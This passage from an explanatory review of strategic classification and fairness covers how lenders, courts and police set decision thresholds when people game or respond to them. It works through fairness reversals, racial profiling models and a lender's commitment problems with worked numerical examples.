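This example uses the lender's two bell curves and two equally large groups. In one group 70% of applicants have prepared, and in the other 30% have. These shares are now fixed, so the only choice left is whether an unprepared applicant cheats. The cost of cheating is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender again gains 1 on a good loan and loses 1 on a bad one.

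| Lender's rule | Group | Signal threshold | Yes to prepared applicants | Unprepared applicants who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, ignoring cheating | 70% prepared | −0.35 | 91% | 28% |
| Separate thresholds, ignoring cheating | 30% prepared | 1.35 | 36% | 28% |
| Separate thresholds, expecting cheating | 70% prepared | −0.68 | 95% | 20% |
| Separate thresholds, expecting cheating | 30% prepared | 2.01 | 16% | 13% |
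| Equal true positive rates, expecting cheating | both | 0.50 | 69% | 38% |

A lender that expects cheating moves each threshold away from the crossing point at 0.5, because that shrinks the reward for cheating. It becomes more lenient toward the mostly prepared group and stricter toward the mostly unprepared group, where honest, prepared applicants' chance of a loan drops from 36% to 16%. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that expecting cheating always discourages it, and can make decisions less equal when one group is mostly qualified and the other mostly not. If both groups are mostly unqualified, expecting cheating may reduce the inequality or reverse which group is worse off.

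They also consider a decision-maker who must satisfy a fairness constraint. In the table, requiring equal true positive rates forces the lender to use one threshold for both groups, and the most profitable threshold is exactly 0.5. Cheating then rises to 38% in both groups. The constraint helps the prepared applicants in the second group a great deal, but the lender loses money because it makes more bad loans.

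A constraint can also discourage cheating in one group. If both groups are mostly unprepared, both separate thresholds are above 0.5, and a common threshold lies between them. Moving to the common threshold takes the better-prepared group further from 0.5, so its members cheat less, and brings the other group closer, so its members cheat more. A regulator who imposes equal rates therefore can't assume that they won't affect cheating, and needs to know roughly where each group's threshold started. Zhang and colleagues also find that a decision-maker that fails to expect cheating can sometimes earn more with a fairness constraint than without one.

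### Fair rules that become less fair

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, compare an ordinary classifier, which is as accurate as possible, with a fair one that gives up some accuracy to make a measure such as the acceptance rate more equal across groups. Both are trained on the assumption that nobody will game them. People then do, each changing features as long as the cost is within a budget. The paper calls it a fairness reversal when, at some budget, the fair classifier treats the groups less equally than the ordinary one.

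This happens even if gaming is equally hard for everyone. Suppose test scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 and averages of 60 and 50, and an ordinary rule accepts anyone who scores at least 60. A designer who wants more equal acceptance rates can reject more people or accept more. If everyone can then add up to 15 points to their score, each cut-off accepts the same people as a cut-off 15 points lower would without gaming.

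| Rule | Cut-off | Difference in acceptance rates without gaming | Difference when everyone can add 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 34 points | 24 points |
| More equal, by rejecting more people | 70 | 14 points | 38 points |
| More equal, by accepting more people | 45 | 24 points | 2 points |

The strict rule looked fairest because it rejected nearly everybody. The people it newly excluded from the higher-scoring group were just below the cut-off, so they needed the least gaming to get back in. Estornell and colleagues prove that whenever the fair rule accepts only some of the people the ordinary rule accepts, there is a budget at which reversal occurs. The strict rule also becomes more accurate than the ordinary rule at some budget, because it resists gaming better. With unlimited gaming, everyone gets in under any rule and the difference between the groups disappears.

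They tested for reversals on five standard datasets for predicting income, neighbourhood crime, bar exam results, school maths grades and creditworthiness. The protected groups were defined by sex, race or age. They trained four common types of classifier, applied three methods for making them fairer, and then simulated the gaming. Reversals were common but far from universal.

Three of their illustrations, each using two features, show how much depends on the way a classifier becomes fairer:

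- For income, the ordinary classifier accepted 63% of men and 45% of women. The fair one accepted 42% and 39%, so most of the improvement came from turning men down.
- For crime, acceptance fell from 84% to 62% for white communities and from 26% to 23% for the others.
- For bar exam results, acceptance of white students barely changed, from 64% to 62%, while acceptance of the others rose from 35% to 51%.

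Classifiers designed to be fair became less fair than ordinary ones where they had narrowed the difference between groups mostly by excluding people. The bar exam classifier, which had mostly included more people, stayed fairer than the ordinary one over a wide range of gaming budgets. Estornell and colleagues also find that a light emphasis on fairness is riskier than a heavy one, because excluding people near the cut-off often narrows the difference with the least loss of accuracy.

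The people in these experiments are simulated, and they game the classifiers perfectly within their budgets. The classifiers don't account for gaming, and Estornell and colleagues leave open what would happen if they did. The results are a stronger reason to be cautious about fairness measured on old data than to avoid deliberately correcting a disadvantage. Someone who wants to make such a correction can reasonably conclude that accepting more people from the disadvantaged group is safer than rejecting more from the other.

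That conclusion is harder to support when people can improve as well as game the rule. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models applicants who can do either, and compares a firm that anticipates their responses with one that does not. A fairness constraint reduces the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve and increases the advantaged group's. Among people who are already qualified, it also reduces gaming in the disadvantaged group and increases it in the advantaged group. In numerical experiments, the disadvantaged group loses more of its incentive to improve when the firm does not anticipate how people will respond.

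This resembles Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, in which an easier standard gives people less reason to become qualified. Together with the reversal results, it suggests that accepting more people from the disadvantaged group protects equality against gaming but may give them less reason to improve. Which effect matters more depends on whether applicants mostly game or mostly improve, which a firm cannot know without measuring it.

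### Who knows the rule

In all of these models, people see the rule before they respond. Keeping it secret might help if people did not try to game it anyway. If the college secretly used a cut-off of 50 and no student bought coaching, it would make no mistakes and nobody would waste money. But students would have to believe that coaching was pointless, and the secret could leak, as Hardt and colleagues warn. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations.

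Secrecy is worse when the college expects coaching and sets its cut-off accordingly. Say that it uses 70, but students think that 50 is enough. Qualified students who start between 50 and 70 don't bother with coaching, and the college rejects them all. What happens to each group's qualified students depends on who finds out:

- If nobody knows the cut-off, the college rejects 40% of them in both groups.
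- If only group A knows, it rejects none from group A and 40% from group B.
- If everyone knows, it rejects none from group A and 20% from group B, who can't afford to reach 70.

Publishing the cut-off halves the number of qualified students in group B who miss out, but group B is still worse off than group A. Keeping the rule completely secret treats the groups equally, but both do badly. The gap is largest when the rule leaks to only one group, and in practice a leak seems likelier to reach people with well-connected families and expensive schools. Milli and colleagues cite research showing that many high-achieving students from poor families don't apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them. They treat the lack of information as another burden on these students. A college can remove much of this burden, unlike the price of coaching,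 by explaining its admissions and financial aid.

Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution could begin with the cut-off that ignores gaming and raise it gradually as people learn how the rule works. This spares applicants some expense in the early years. The approach assumes, however, that groups learn at about the same speed. If group A learns faster, the college will raise the cut-off in response to group A's coaching while many students in group B still don't know they need coaching.

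*Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) argues that disclosing a fairness constraint and keeping it private both fail. If the constraint is public, the advantaged group can use it to game the rule more effectively, and fairness may reverse. If it is private, the decision-maker rejects qualified people. The paper looks for a middle course, in which applicants are only partly aware of the constraint and act on their beliefs about it.

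The college's separate cut-offs of 70 and 60 run into the same difficulty. A student in group B who starts at 55 will buy the 5 points she needs only if she knows that her cut-off is 60. If she thinks it is 70, she would need 15 points at a cost of 1.50, so she doesn't try, and the college rejects her. Keeping the lower cut-off secret therefore helps only those who already score 60 or more. But once the college announces it, students in group A have a reason to claim membership of group B. Estornell and colleagues included this possibility in their experiments with classifiers that use group membership. The reversals were more dramatic than with classifiers that ignore it, and for one method the results changed abruptly at the budget that first allowed people to lie about their group. A decision-maker that wants to apply different cut-offs openly needs a way to check people's group membership,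 which is easier for age than for race.

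## When the evidence is better, or gathered more often, for one group

The same score can mean different things in different groups for reasons other than gaming. A lender's data may omit something that matters more for one group, or contain less information about that group's members. Police may stop one group more often, so that courts see more evidence about that group. In some of these cases a group-blind rule does worse than one that uses group membership, and in others no rule can fix the problem.

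### Scores that run too low

Suppose the score in the lender example ignores rent payments, so group B's scores run 0.5 lower than group A's at the same level of preparation, and everything else stays the same. If the lender commits to a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, it approves 50% of prepared applicants and 16% of unprepared applicants in group B, compared with 69% and 31% in group A. The incentive gap is 0.341 in group B and 0.383 in group A, so 34% of group B prepare, compared with 38% of group A. If the lender lowers group B's threshold to 0, group B's members face the same chances as group A's, and the share who prepare returns to 38%.

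The effect on preparation is small because the gap changes slowly near its peak. A shortfall of 1 would cut the gap to 0.242, and a shortfall of 1.5 would cut it to 0.136. But even the shortfall of 0.5 lowers the share of group B that gets a loan from 46% to 28%, which someone who looked only at incentives would miss.

Jung and colleagues cover this case by writing the signal of a person who chose the behaviour as

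signal = μ + σ · η + m

Here μ shifts the whole group's signals up or down, η is random noise, σ sets the size of the noise, and m is the amount that the behaviour adds to the signal of anyone who chooses it. In the example, m and σ are both 1, and μ is 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The widest gap a rule can create depends only on m/σ, which measures how informative the signal is. If m/σ is the same in both groups, the rule that best encourages good behaviour gives both groups the same error rates. When the score is biased because μ differs, that rule needs a different signal threshold for each group, so it cannot be group-blind.

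The lender still has to know that the score is biased. Otherwise, it could conclude from group B's low scores that few people in the group prepare and raise their threshold, when a biased score calls for a lower one. Repayment records may not reveal the bias. With the biased score and a common threshold of 0.5, 64% of group A applicants who score exactly 0.5 have prepared, but only 46% of group B's, because fewer people in group B prepare overall. An auditor who compared repayment at equal scores would conclude that the score is biased in group B's favor.

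A better check for bias is to compare the scores of people in each group who did prepare. In the credit data that Milli and colleagues used, black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than others who repaid. This is consistent with bias in the score but doesn't prove it, since borrowers who repay can still differ in how risky they were.

### Scores that carry less information

Now suppose group B's scores are right on average but twice as noisy, perhaps because its members have shorter credit histories. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The best threshold for group B is still 0.5, the same as for group A, but the lender now approves about 60% of prepared applicants and 40% of the others, a gap of only 0.197, and 20% of group B prepare.

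A regulator might still want to equalise something across the groups. The table compares the options when the groups are the same size and the lender gets as many people to prepare as each constraint allows.

| Rule | Gap in A | Gap in B | Prepare in A | Prepare in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest gap for each group | 0.383 | 0.197 | 64% | 20% |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.382 | 0.194 | 64% | 19% |
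| Equal gaps | 0.197 | 0.197 | 33% | 20% |

Equalising false positive rates raises crime only slightly here. Equalising the gaps halves the incentive in group A and does nothing for group B, whose gap was already as wide as it could be. Jung and colleagues prove that, for all signals of the form above, equalising either the false positive rates or the true positive rates gives less crime than equalising the gaps, but more than the best rule. If the noise is symmetric, as with bell curves, it makes no difference which of the two rates the court equalises.

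They also give a condition that applies to signals of any shape. Equalising one error rate is sure to beat equalising the gaps exactly when the better-measured group has a range of thresholds at which the lender would approve more prepared and fewer unprepared applicants than at the other group's best threshold. In the lending example, the lender approves 60% of prepared and 40% of unprepared applicants at group B's best threshold, and any threshold between 0.25 and 0.75 for group A improves on both figures.

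If the lender equalises both error rates at once, the gaps match too, so it loses at least as much as in the last row of the table. It would have to make its decisions about group A as unreliable as those about group B. The tax office in the earlier example did this to group X, then made up for the weaker incentive with larger rebates. Unless the stakes change, ProPublica's full standard becomes expensive when the evidence about one group is poorer.

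The best rule can produce unequal error rates even when the evidence is equally good for both groups. Suppose noise occasionally pushes scores far too high in one group, and mirror-image noise pushes them far too low in the other. Jung and colleagues show that the widest possible gap between the approval rates of prepared and unprepared applicants is then the same for the two groups, and the best rule achieves it in both. With the Gumbel, a common skewed distribution, that rule approves 79% of prepared and 44% of unprepared applicants in the first group, and 56% and 21% in the second, a gap of 35 percentage points in each. Requiring equal error rates would weaken the incentive to prepare in at least one group.

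The lender could do more for group B by collecting better evidence than by adjusting any threshold. If it made group B's scores as informative as group A's, the share who prepare would rise from 20% to 38%. With the noisy scores, the share would rise that much only if a loan were worth almost twice as much.

### When equal base rates come for free

Equalising base rates can get more people to prepare than equalising the gaps, but only if the evidence is sufficiently clearer for the group with higher costs. In the lender example with equally large groups, the two policies get the same number of people to prepare when group B's score is about 1.4 times as informative as group A's. The widest gap in group B is then 0.51. Equalising the base rates gets 51% of each group to prepare, while equalising the gaps gets 64% of group A and 38% of group B. When group B's score is about 1.8 times as informative,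 the best threshold for each group gets 64% of both groups to prepare, so a lender that only wanted as much preparation as possible would equalise the base rates without trying to. Its error rates would still differ, because it would approve 82% of prepared applicants in group B and 69% in group A. The base rates match here because group B's clearer evidence happens to offset its higher costs, so the lender can't rely on this if the evidence is poorer for the disadvantaged group.

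### Police who look for successful searches

So far the lender has seen a score for everyone. But courts see evidence only about people the police have chosen to stop. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) studied 1,590 searches by state police on a Maryland motorway between 1995 and 1999. Black motorists accounted for 63% of the searches but 18% of the motorists on the road, according to a study for the American Civil Liberties Union. Officers found drugs on black and white motorists at nearly the same rate, and on Hispanic motorists at a lower rate.

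Their model explains how officers can search two groups at different rates and still have the same success rate in both. Each officer wants to make arrests but finds searching a burden. Motorists weigh the gain from carrying drugs against the risk of a search. If members of one group carry drugs more often, officers search that group more, which deters some of its members. Officers without prejudice keep shifting their searches toward that group until a search is equally likely to succeed in either group. An officer who disliked one group would search its members even when those searches were less likely to succeed.

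Persico (2002), in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, asked whether crime would fall if police had to search both groups at the same rate, which is how he defines fair policing. The answer depends on how strongly each group responds to the risk of being searched.

In an invented example, groups X and Y have 1,000 drivers each, and police can make 500 searches. Without searches, 50% of X and 40% of Y would carry drugs. Each 10-point rise in the search rate persuades 5% of X's drivers and 10% of Y's to stop carrying drugs, until only the tenth of Y's drivers who cannot be deterred still do. X therefore offends more and responds less to searches. In the last two rows, X responds more than Y. There, 60% of X would carry drugs without searches, and a 10-point rise in the search rate persuades 10% of X's drivers and 5% of Y's to stop.

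| Who responds more | Police approach | Searches of X | Searches of Y | Carriers in X | Carriers in Y | All carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Likeliest finds | 400 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Y | Equal search rates | 250 | 250 | 375 | 150 | 525 |
| Y | Least crime | 200 | 300 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| X | Likeliest finds | 300 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| X | Equal search rates | 250 | 250 | 350 | 275 | 625 |

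Officers who search the people most likely to be carrying contraband end up with a 30% success rate in both groups, whichever group responds more to searches. If Y responds more, requiring equal search rates moves 150 searches from X to Y. This adds 75 carriers in X and removes 150 in Y, so total crime falls. If X responds more, equal search rates increase crime.

The officers in the first case make a mistake because they look at how many people in a group carry drugs, while crime depends on how many would stop carrying them if police searched a little more. One more search of X is as likely to find drugs as one more search of Y, but it deters half as many people. To minimize crime, police would search Y more often than X, although Y offends less.

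### The quantile condition

Persico states his condition in terms of a quantile-quantile plot of drivers' tipping points. A driver's tipping point is the lowest search rate at which she would stop carrying drugs. The plot ranks the drivers in each group by tipping point and pairs the tipping point at each rank in X with the one at the same rank in Y.

When Y responds more, reducing the share of carriers from 40% to 30% requires raising the search rate by 20 percentage points in X but only 10 in Y. Tipping points in X are twice as far apart, so the plot's slope is 2. Moving a few searches from X to Y then lowers crime, because drivers' tipping points are closer together in Y. When the slope is below 1, the same move raises crime. The slope should be measured at the ranks where police have settled, because the drivers there are the ones who would be swayed by a small change in searching. If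 the slope stays above 1 over a wide enough range, the argument also covers a larger change.

People in Persico's model differ only in what they could earn legally, so the spread of tipping points comes from the spread of those earnings. Nobody observes the legal earnings that a criminal gave up, but an earlier version of the paper, *Racial Fairness and Effectiveness of Policing*, sets out conditions under which reported incomes can stand in for them. According to *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (Dominitz and Knowles, 2005), Persico's analysis of reported earnings suggests a slope below 1, which would mean that a small step towards equal search rates increases crime.

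This is weak evidence for defending unequal searches, because people also differ in their taste for risk and their fear of prison, which could make the distribution of tipping points quite different. Persico also asks what fairness means if part of the harm of a search is the stigma of being singled out by police, since equal search rates may not capture that harm.

### A court that depends on the police

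Jung and colleagues add police of this kind to their model of a court. The court first commits to a rule for convicting people. Police, who have limited capacity, then decide how often to inspect each group, and people decide whether to offend. If police inspect a share θ of a group, its members offend when their net gain from crime, divided by the penalty, is at least θ · Δ. If police never inspect a group, the court's rule can't deter its members, however good the rule is.

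The court should still use the rule that makes the gap Δ as wide as possible in both groups, whether the court or the police control inspections. A wider gap makes each inspection deter more, so police can inspect more people elsewhere. Error rates among inspected people are therefore equal across groups.

Even when these rates are equal, the two groups can be treated unequally. With the earlier bell curves, the best rule convicts 31% of the innocent people who reach the court. If police inspect 40% of group X and 10% of group Y, the court convicts about 12% of X's innocent members and 3% of Y's. Jung and colleagues note that researchers usually calculate error rates only for people who were inspected, because those are the people in the data. A regulator who looked only for unequal error rates would miss this difference, and would need to check inspection rates as well.

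The police can also undo much of the court's work. Suppose the two groups respond to policing in the same way, except that one needs more of it to reach any given offending rate. Police who equalise success rates then settle on the split with the least crime if extra policing has diminishing returns, and on the split with the most crime if it has increasing returns. With increasing returns, for example, a little more policing might cut either group's offending by 6 percentage points, while a little less raises it by only 4. Moving inspections from either group to the other would then lower crime. Increasing returns are plausible when police search few people and most offenders are far from giving up crime.

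In Nurhan and Short's *Modeling Crime Response to Deterrence* (2025), police may choose suspects more accurately from one group while trial evidence is clearer for the other. The judge applies one posterior threshold to everyone and starts from the crime rate of the whole society, because Nurhan and Short consider it prejudiced to start from each group's own rate. Equal false positive rates then generally don't minimise crime, and sometimes the judge can't achieve them at all. In the most extreme case, police separate the guilty from the innocent in one group better than the trial evidence can. A judge who wanted only to minimise crime would then convict everyone police had investigated in that group, while acquitting some suspects from the other.

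### What search records can reveal about police

Knowles and colleagues propose a test for police prejudice that needs very little data. If searches succeed less often for one group than for another, the test implies that officers are prejudiced against that group. By this test, many American police forces appeared prejudiced in the early 2000s. Dominitz and Knowles report that searches in Missouri in 2001 succeeded 22% of the time with white motorists, 15% with black motorists and 11% with Hispanic motorists, with similar patterns in Florida, Minneapolis and Pennsylvania.

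The test assumes that police want successful searches. Dominitz and Knowles ask what can be learned from the records if police want to minimise crime instead. Unprejudiced police would then divide their searches so that one more search would deter the same number of people in either group, which doesn't restrict success rates. In the example above, if Y drivers respond more to searches, unprejudiced police who minimise crime find drugs on 40% of the X drivers they search and 10% of the Y drivers. If X drivers respond more, the same police search only X drivers and find drugs on 10% of them, while 40% of Y drivers carry drugs and are never searched.

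Search and success rates therefore can't prove prejudice by themselves. Dominitz and Knowles show that the test still works if the group that offends more has more widely spread tipping points, with fewer of them at higher search rates. A high search rate combined with a low success rate then points to prejudice. If that group's tipping points are closer together, unprejudiced police produce the same pattern. The test is valid under the same conditions if police aim to reduce only unpunished crime rather than all crime.

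Persico's earnings data point to the case where the test fails. Police accused of bias could therefore defend themselves by showing that the group they search more is also more responsive to searches. But this defence works only if the police aim to minimise crime. *Do Police Maximize Arrests or Minimize Crime* (Stashko, 2020) finds evidence that American officers search to maximise arrests. If that is right, the simpler test applies, and Missouri's figures count against its police.

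### The argument from elasticities

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt used responsiveness to argue against profiling altogether. In the model, as Shalizi describes it in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, members of a minority are more likely to be criminals, and the police must decide whether to profile. If the minority's offending responds less to policing than the majority's (economists would call it less elastic), profiling deters few minority members and encourages more of everyone else to offend, as in the rows of the table where Y responds more. In *Henry Louis Gates and Racial Profiling*, Harcourt (2009) calls profiling in policing counter-productive to reducing crime.

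*Targeting the Majority* (2006) makes a related distinction between groups that commit more crime on average and people who are close to giving it up. Police who want to deter crime should care about the latter, who may belong mostly to the group that offends less.

The argument's weak point is that nobody has estimated the elasticities from search records. Harcourt concedes in *Against Prediction* that the new data on police searches contain no measure of comparative offending or elasticity. To estimate them, a researcher would need to see how drivers responded when search rates changed for reasons unrelated to their behavior, as Paul Heaton did with policing reforms in New Jersey. Without such evidence, the model could just as well support profiling, because the minority may be the more elastic group, as Persico's earnings data suggest.

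Harcourt also asks whether profiling has a ratchet effect. In the example, officers who search the people most likely to be carrying catch 120 carriers from X and 30 from Y if Y responds more. Group X then makes up 80% of the people caught but only half of the carriers. A police force that divided next year's searches according to this year's arrests would keep searching X four times as often, and a judge who learned about the groups from arrest records would badly overestimate the difference between them. The error is avoidable if the force also records how many people it searches from each group, because those records would show that searches of both groups had the same success rate.

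Better information about individuals can weaken deterrence. In the model in *Privacy, Transparency, and Policing* (Ichihashi, 2023), police can learn for free how much each citizen stands to gain from crime, but can't search everyone. If they learn this secretly, they search only the people most likely to offend. Everyone else can then offend without being searched, so almost everyone commits a crime. If citizens can see what data police collect, police choose to learn only some of this information, and in particular avoid identifying the people with the most to gain. This restores deterrence, but a group with lower incomes still faces more searches on average.

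Police have to decide how often to search each group even when no one has measured how much searches deter offending. In *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*, Manski studies a planner who knows how often people offend under the current search rates and knows that more searching never increases offending, but doesn't know how much it reduces offending. The planner first rules out any policy that another policy is certain to match or beat. She can then choose the policy with the least bad worst case, or the one whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

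In the example, a planner who sees 30% of both groups carrying drugs, at 400 searches of X and 100 of Y, can't tell which group responds more. If she switched to 250 searches of each, the number of carriers could in principle be anywhere from 300 to 1,300. If she wanted to guard against the worst case, she would keep the current split, but that would preserve whatever the police were already doing, including any prejudice behind it. She could learn more by changing search rates slightly in a few places and watching what drivers do.

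## What the decision-maker wants and whether it can keep its commitment

The court in Jung and colleagues' model wants less crime and the lender wants profit, and both do better when more people behave well. Many institutions would say they have a more modest aim, to make as few mistakes as possible. That aim can have odd results when people respond to the rule, because one way to make fewer mistakes is to make people easier to predict.

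### Rewarding the lowest scores

In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty let the decision-maker attach any value to each kind of right and wrong decision, and work out which rule it should commit to. They prove that some rule with a single cut-off is always best, even if the decision-maker can approve only a limited share of people. That rule may be a positive threshold rule, which approves people who score at or above the cut-off, or a negative threshold rule, which approves people who score at or below it. Under a negative threshold rule, better evidence of good behaviour counts against a person.

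Their example uses the same two bell curves as the lender example. A yes is worth 4. The cost of complying also follows a bell curve, centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For 16% of people the cost is negative, so they would comply without any reward.

| Most accurate rule of each kind | Who gets a yes | Accuracy | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive threshold | scores of −0.26 or more | 85% | 91% |
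| Negative threshold | scores of −1.55 or less | 87% | 7% |

The negative rule approves about 6% of the people who don't comply and almost nobody who does. Complying therefore slightly lowers a person's chance of approval, and more than half of those who would otherwise have complied decide not to. Nearly everyone is then a non-complier, so the decision-maker is right about most people by rejecting them. Accuracy is hardest to achieve when half of a group complies, because the base rate is then uninformative and the decision-maker can rely only on the signal. If few people comply to begin with, pushing the base rate towards zero can be better for accuracy than raising it past half.

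A decision-maker with one goal can therefore push two groups in opposite directions. Suppose a second group of the same size has costs that are 0.5 lower on average, so that half of its members would comply without a reward. The most accurate rule for this group is a positive threshold of about −0.6, which gets 96% of them to comply, while compliance in the first group stays at 7%. If the decision-maker had to use one group-blind rule, the most accurate positive threshold would be about −0.37. Compliance would then rise to 88% in the first group and 98% in the second, and overall accuracy would fall by less than two percentage points.

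The lender in the earlier example doesn't have this problem, although its goal looks similar. The table shows how much each kind of decision-maker values the four possible outcomes.

| Goal | Yes, complied | No, complied | Yes, did not comply | No, did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lender's profit | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| As much compliance as possible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

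Adding up the first two rows over a whole group gives a simple relation:

accuracy = profit per applicant + share of the group that did not comply

If behaviour is fixed, the last term is constant, so the most accurate rule is also the most profitable. If behaviour responds to the rule, a decision-maker that wants accuracy gains from every person who doesn't comply, but the lender gains nothing from them.

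Penn and Patty give conditions under which a decision-maker never gains from a negative threshold that discourages compliance:

- Whichever decision it makes, it is at least as happy if the person complied.
- It does not prefer the wrong decision both for people who complied and for people who didn't.

They also construct cases in which a decision-maker that breaks one of these conditions does best with a negative threshold. The lender meets both conditions. A decision-maker that maximizes accuracy breaks the first, because a refusal counts for 1 if the person did not comply and 0 if she did. It can avoid this problem by changing its goal slightly, such as by approving people only when they are at least, say, 60% likely to have complied.

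A lender seems unlikely to announce that it will approve only the worst scores. It would also struggle to keep that promise, since once compliance has fallen to 7%, it could be right 93% of the time by refusing everybody. But the goal of being right as often as possible can do harm without such a strange rule. Once nobody prepares, as happened with group B, a lender that refuses everyone makes no mistakes, so a regulator who ranked lenders by how often they are right would put that lender at the top.

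### Rules for a middle band

Penn and Patty then allow cheating, which improves a person's score and costs a fixed fraction of what complying would cost her. When scores follow bell curves, the best rule has at most two cut-offs, so it may approve only the people in a middle band or everyone outside it.

In one example, a yes is worth 3 and cheating costs 40% as much as complying. Scores are centred on 0 for people who do neither, 1.75 for people who cheat and 2 for people who comply, so cheats are very hard to tell from people who comply. Under the most accurate single threshold, 1.11, 65% comply and the other 35% cheat. A slightly more accurate rule, which refuses only people who score between −0.04 and 1.28, reduces cheating to 21% and compliance to 63%.

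The second rule works by giving people less reason to cheat. Under the single threshold, cheating raises a person's chance of approval from 13% to 74%. Under the second rule, someone who does nothing already has a 58% chance, because the rule approves very low scores, and cheating raises that only to 72%. More people then stay honest, which makes the scores easier to interpret. But the decision-maker has to approve people it has good reason to think did not comply.

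The band can also go the other way. In another example, few people would comply without a reward, and the best single cut-off is a negative one. Penn and Patty found a slightly more accurate rule (88% against 87%) that approves only scores between 0.85 and 1.08. Compliance stays at 6.5%, but 18% of people now cheat, since cheats are the most likely to land in the band. The decision-maker doesn't mind, because it treats cheats as people who didn't comply and refuses nearly all of them.

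Both rules come from numerical searches. Penn and Patty can show that these rules beat every rule with a single cut-off, but not that they beat every other band. The rules improve accuracy by only about one percentage point, and it would be very hard to explain to applicants why 20-point and 80-point exam scripts pass while those in between fail. Penn and Patty suggest that an ordinary threshold combined with a lottery for scarce places could also deter cheating, though somewhat less efficiently.

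### The lender's most profitable promise

The signal threshold of 0.5 gets as many people as possible to prepare for a loan. A lender that commits in advance but cares only about profit would choose slightly different thresholds for the two groups.

| Group | Committed threshold | Prepare | Approved | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 63.8% | 55% | 0.330 |
| A | 0.4 | 63.5% | 59% | 0.335 |
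| B | 0.5 | 38.3% | 46% | 0.074 |
| B | 0.7 | 37.6% | 38% | 0.081 |

Near 0.5 the incentive gap is almost flat, so a small change in the threshold barely affects how many people prepare. The lender can therefore mostly consider whether applicants at the threshold are worth lending to. In group A, 64% of them have prepared, so it lowers the threshold to lend to a few more, while in group B only 38% have, so it raises the threshold to lend to fewer. It stops moving each threshold when the loss of incentive begins to matter, at roughly 0.4 for group A and 0.7 for group B.

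If the groups are equally large, these thresholds raise the lender's total profit by only about 3%. They also reduce group B's preparation only slightly. But they cut the share of group B that gets a loan from 46% to 38%, so people who care about access to credit have more reason to object than people who care only about incentives.

If the law requires one threshold for both groups, the most profitable choice is about 0.49, almost exactly the one that best encourages preparation. This agreement depends on the numbers. If a bad loan cost the lender 3 instead of 1, it would lose money at every common threshold, because its losses on group B would exceed its profits on group A. It would do best to lend to nobody, and a requirement to treat the groups alike can't prevent that. If it could treat the groups differently, it would still refuse group B but would lend to group A at a threshold of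 about 0.65 and earn about 0.12 per applicant.

### The temptation to break it

The harder problem is that the lender can profit by breaking its promise after people have acted on it. Once 38% of group B have prepared because the lender promised a threshold of 0.5, the lender no longer needs the promise to motivate them, and it can increase its profit by raising group B's threshold to 0.98 and lowering group A's to −0.07.

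| What happens | Profit per applicant, group A | Profit per applicant, group B |
|---|---|---|
| The lender keeps its promise | 0.330 | 0.074 |
| The lender breaks it by surprise | 0.356 | 0.094 |
| Applicants expect it to break the promise | 0.299 | 0 |

The lender can benefit from this surprise only once. About 18% of the people in group B who prepared have signals between 0.5 and 0.98, and the lender now refuses them even though they prepared as it asked. If group B's members expect this, the share who prepare falls to zero, as it did under the posterior threshold.

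A single lender that will be lending for many years might keep its promise out of self-interest. Breaking the promise gains it about 0.019 on each applicant from group B, but if the next year's applicants respond by not preparing at all, it loses 0.074 on each of them. Even if it looks only one year ahead, it does better to keep the promise as long as it values next year's profit more than about a quarter as much as this year's.

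This stops working when there are many lenders. Suppose there are twenty, and applicants don't know which one they will meet. If one lender breaks its promise and moves to its own best threshold, the share of group B that prepares falls only from 38.3% to 38.1%. That lender then earns 0.092 per applicant from group B instead of 0.074, every year, as long as the other nineteen keep their promises. The others have the same incentive, and if they all switch, they are back in the third row of the table. Coate and Loury conclude from the same reasoning that employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene.

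### What a regulator can see

A government that imposes a rule on a firm has to be able to tell whether the firm is following it. Coate and Loury doubted that it could, because it would have to see everything the firm relied on. They give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. They also describe a 1991 paper by Lundberg that compares two ways of regulating firms whose personnel policies are hidden: requiring them to reward a listed set of characteristics in the same way for every group, or forbidding them to use characteristics that could stand in for race or sex.

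When regulators see only outcomes, enforcing group-blind hiring can lead firms to consider group membership. Fryer and Loury (2005), in *Affirmative Action and Its Mythology*, imagine an auditor who sees what share of a firm's hires are from a minority but not how many qualified minority candidates applied. A low share could mean that the firm discriminates or that few qualified minority candidates applied, so the auditor will sometimes punish firms that don't discriminate and miss firms that do. To avoid punishment, firms that have no wish to discriminate aim for a safe number of minority hires, which Fryer and Loury call an implicit quota.

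The lender faces the same pressure. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, it approves 55% of group A and 46% of group B. An auditor who saw only those figures could not tell whether the lender had used a stricter threshold for group B or fewer people in group B had prepared. To avoid suspicion, the lender could lower group B's threshold to about 0.21, which would raise the group's approval rate to 55%. Slightly fewer people in group B would prepare, and the lender's profit on the group would fall from 0.074 to 0.026 per applicant. A rule meant to stop the lender from using group membership would therefore give it a reason to do so.

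Automated decisions make this easier to avoid. As Rambachan and colleagues argued for hiring, a regulator that can inspect the data and the decision rule doesn't have to guess from outcomes. It could run the lender's rule on the same applicants and see the threshold each one faced. This works for a fixed formula, but less well if loan officers can override the formula or the lender refits it every week, because a rule that keeps changing does little to commit the lender.

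### Blind rules that can still tell

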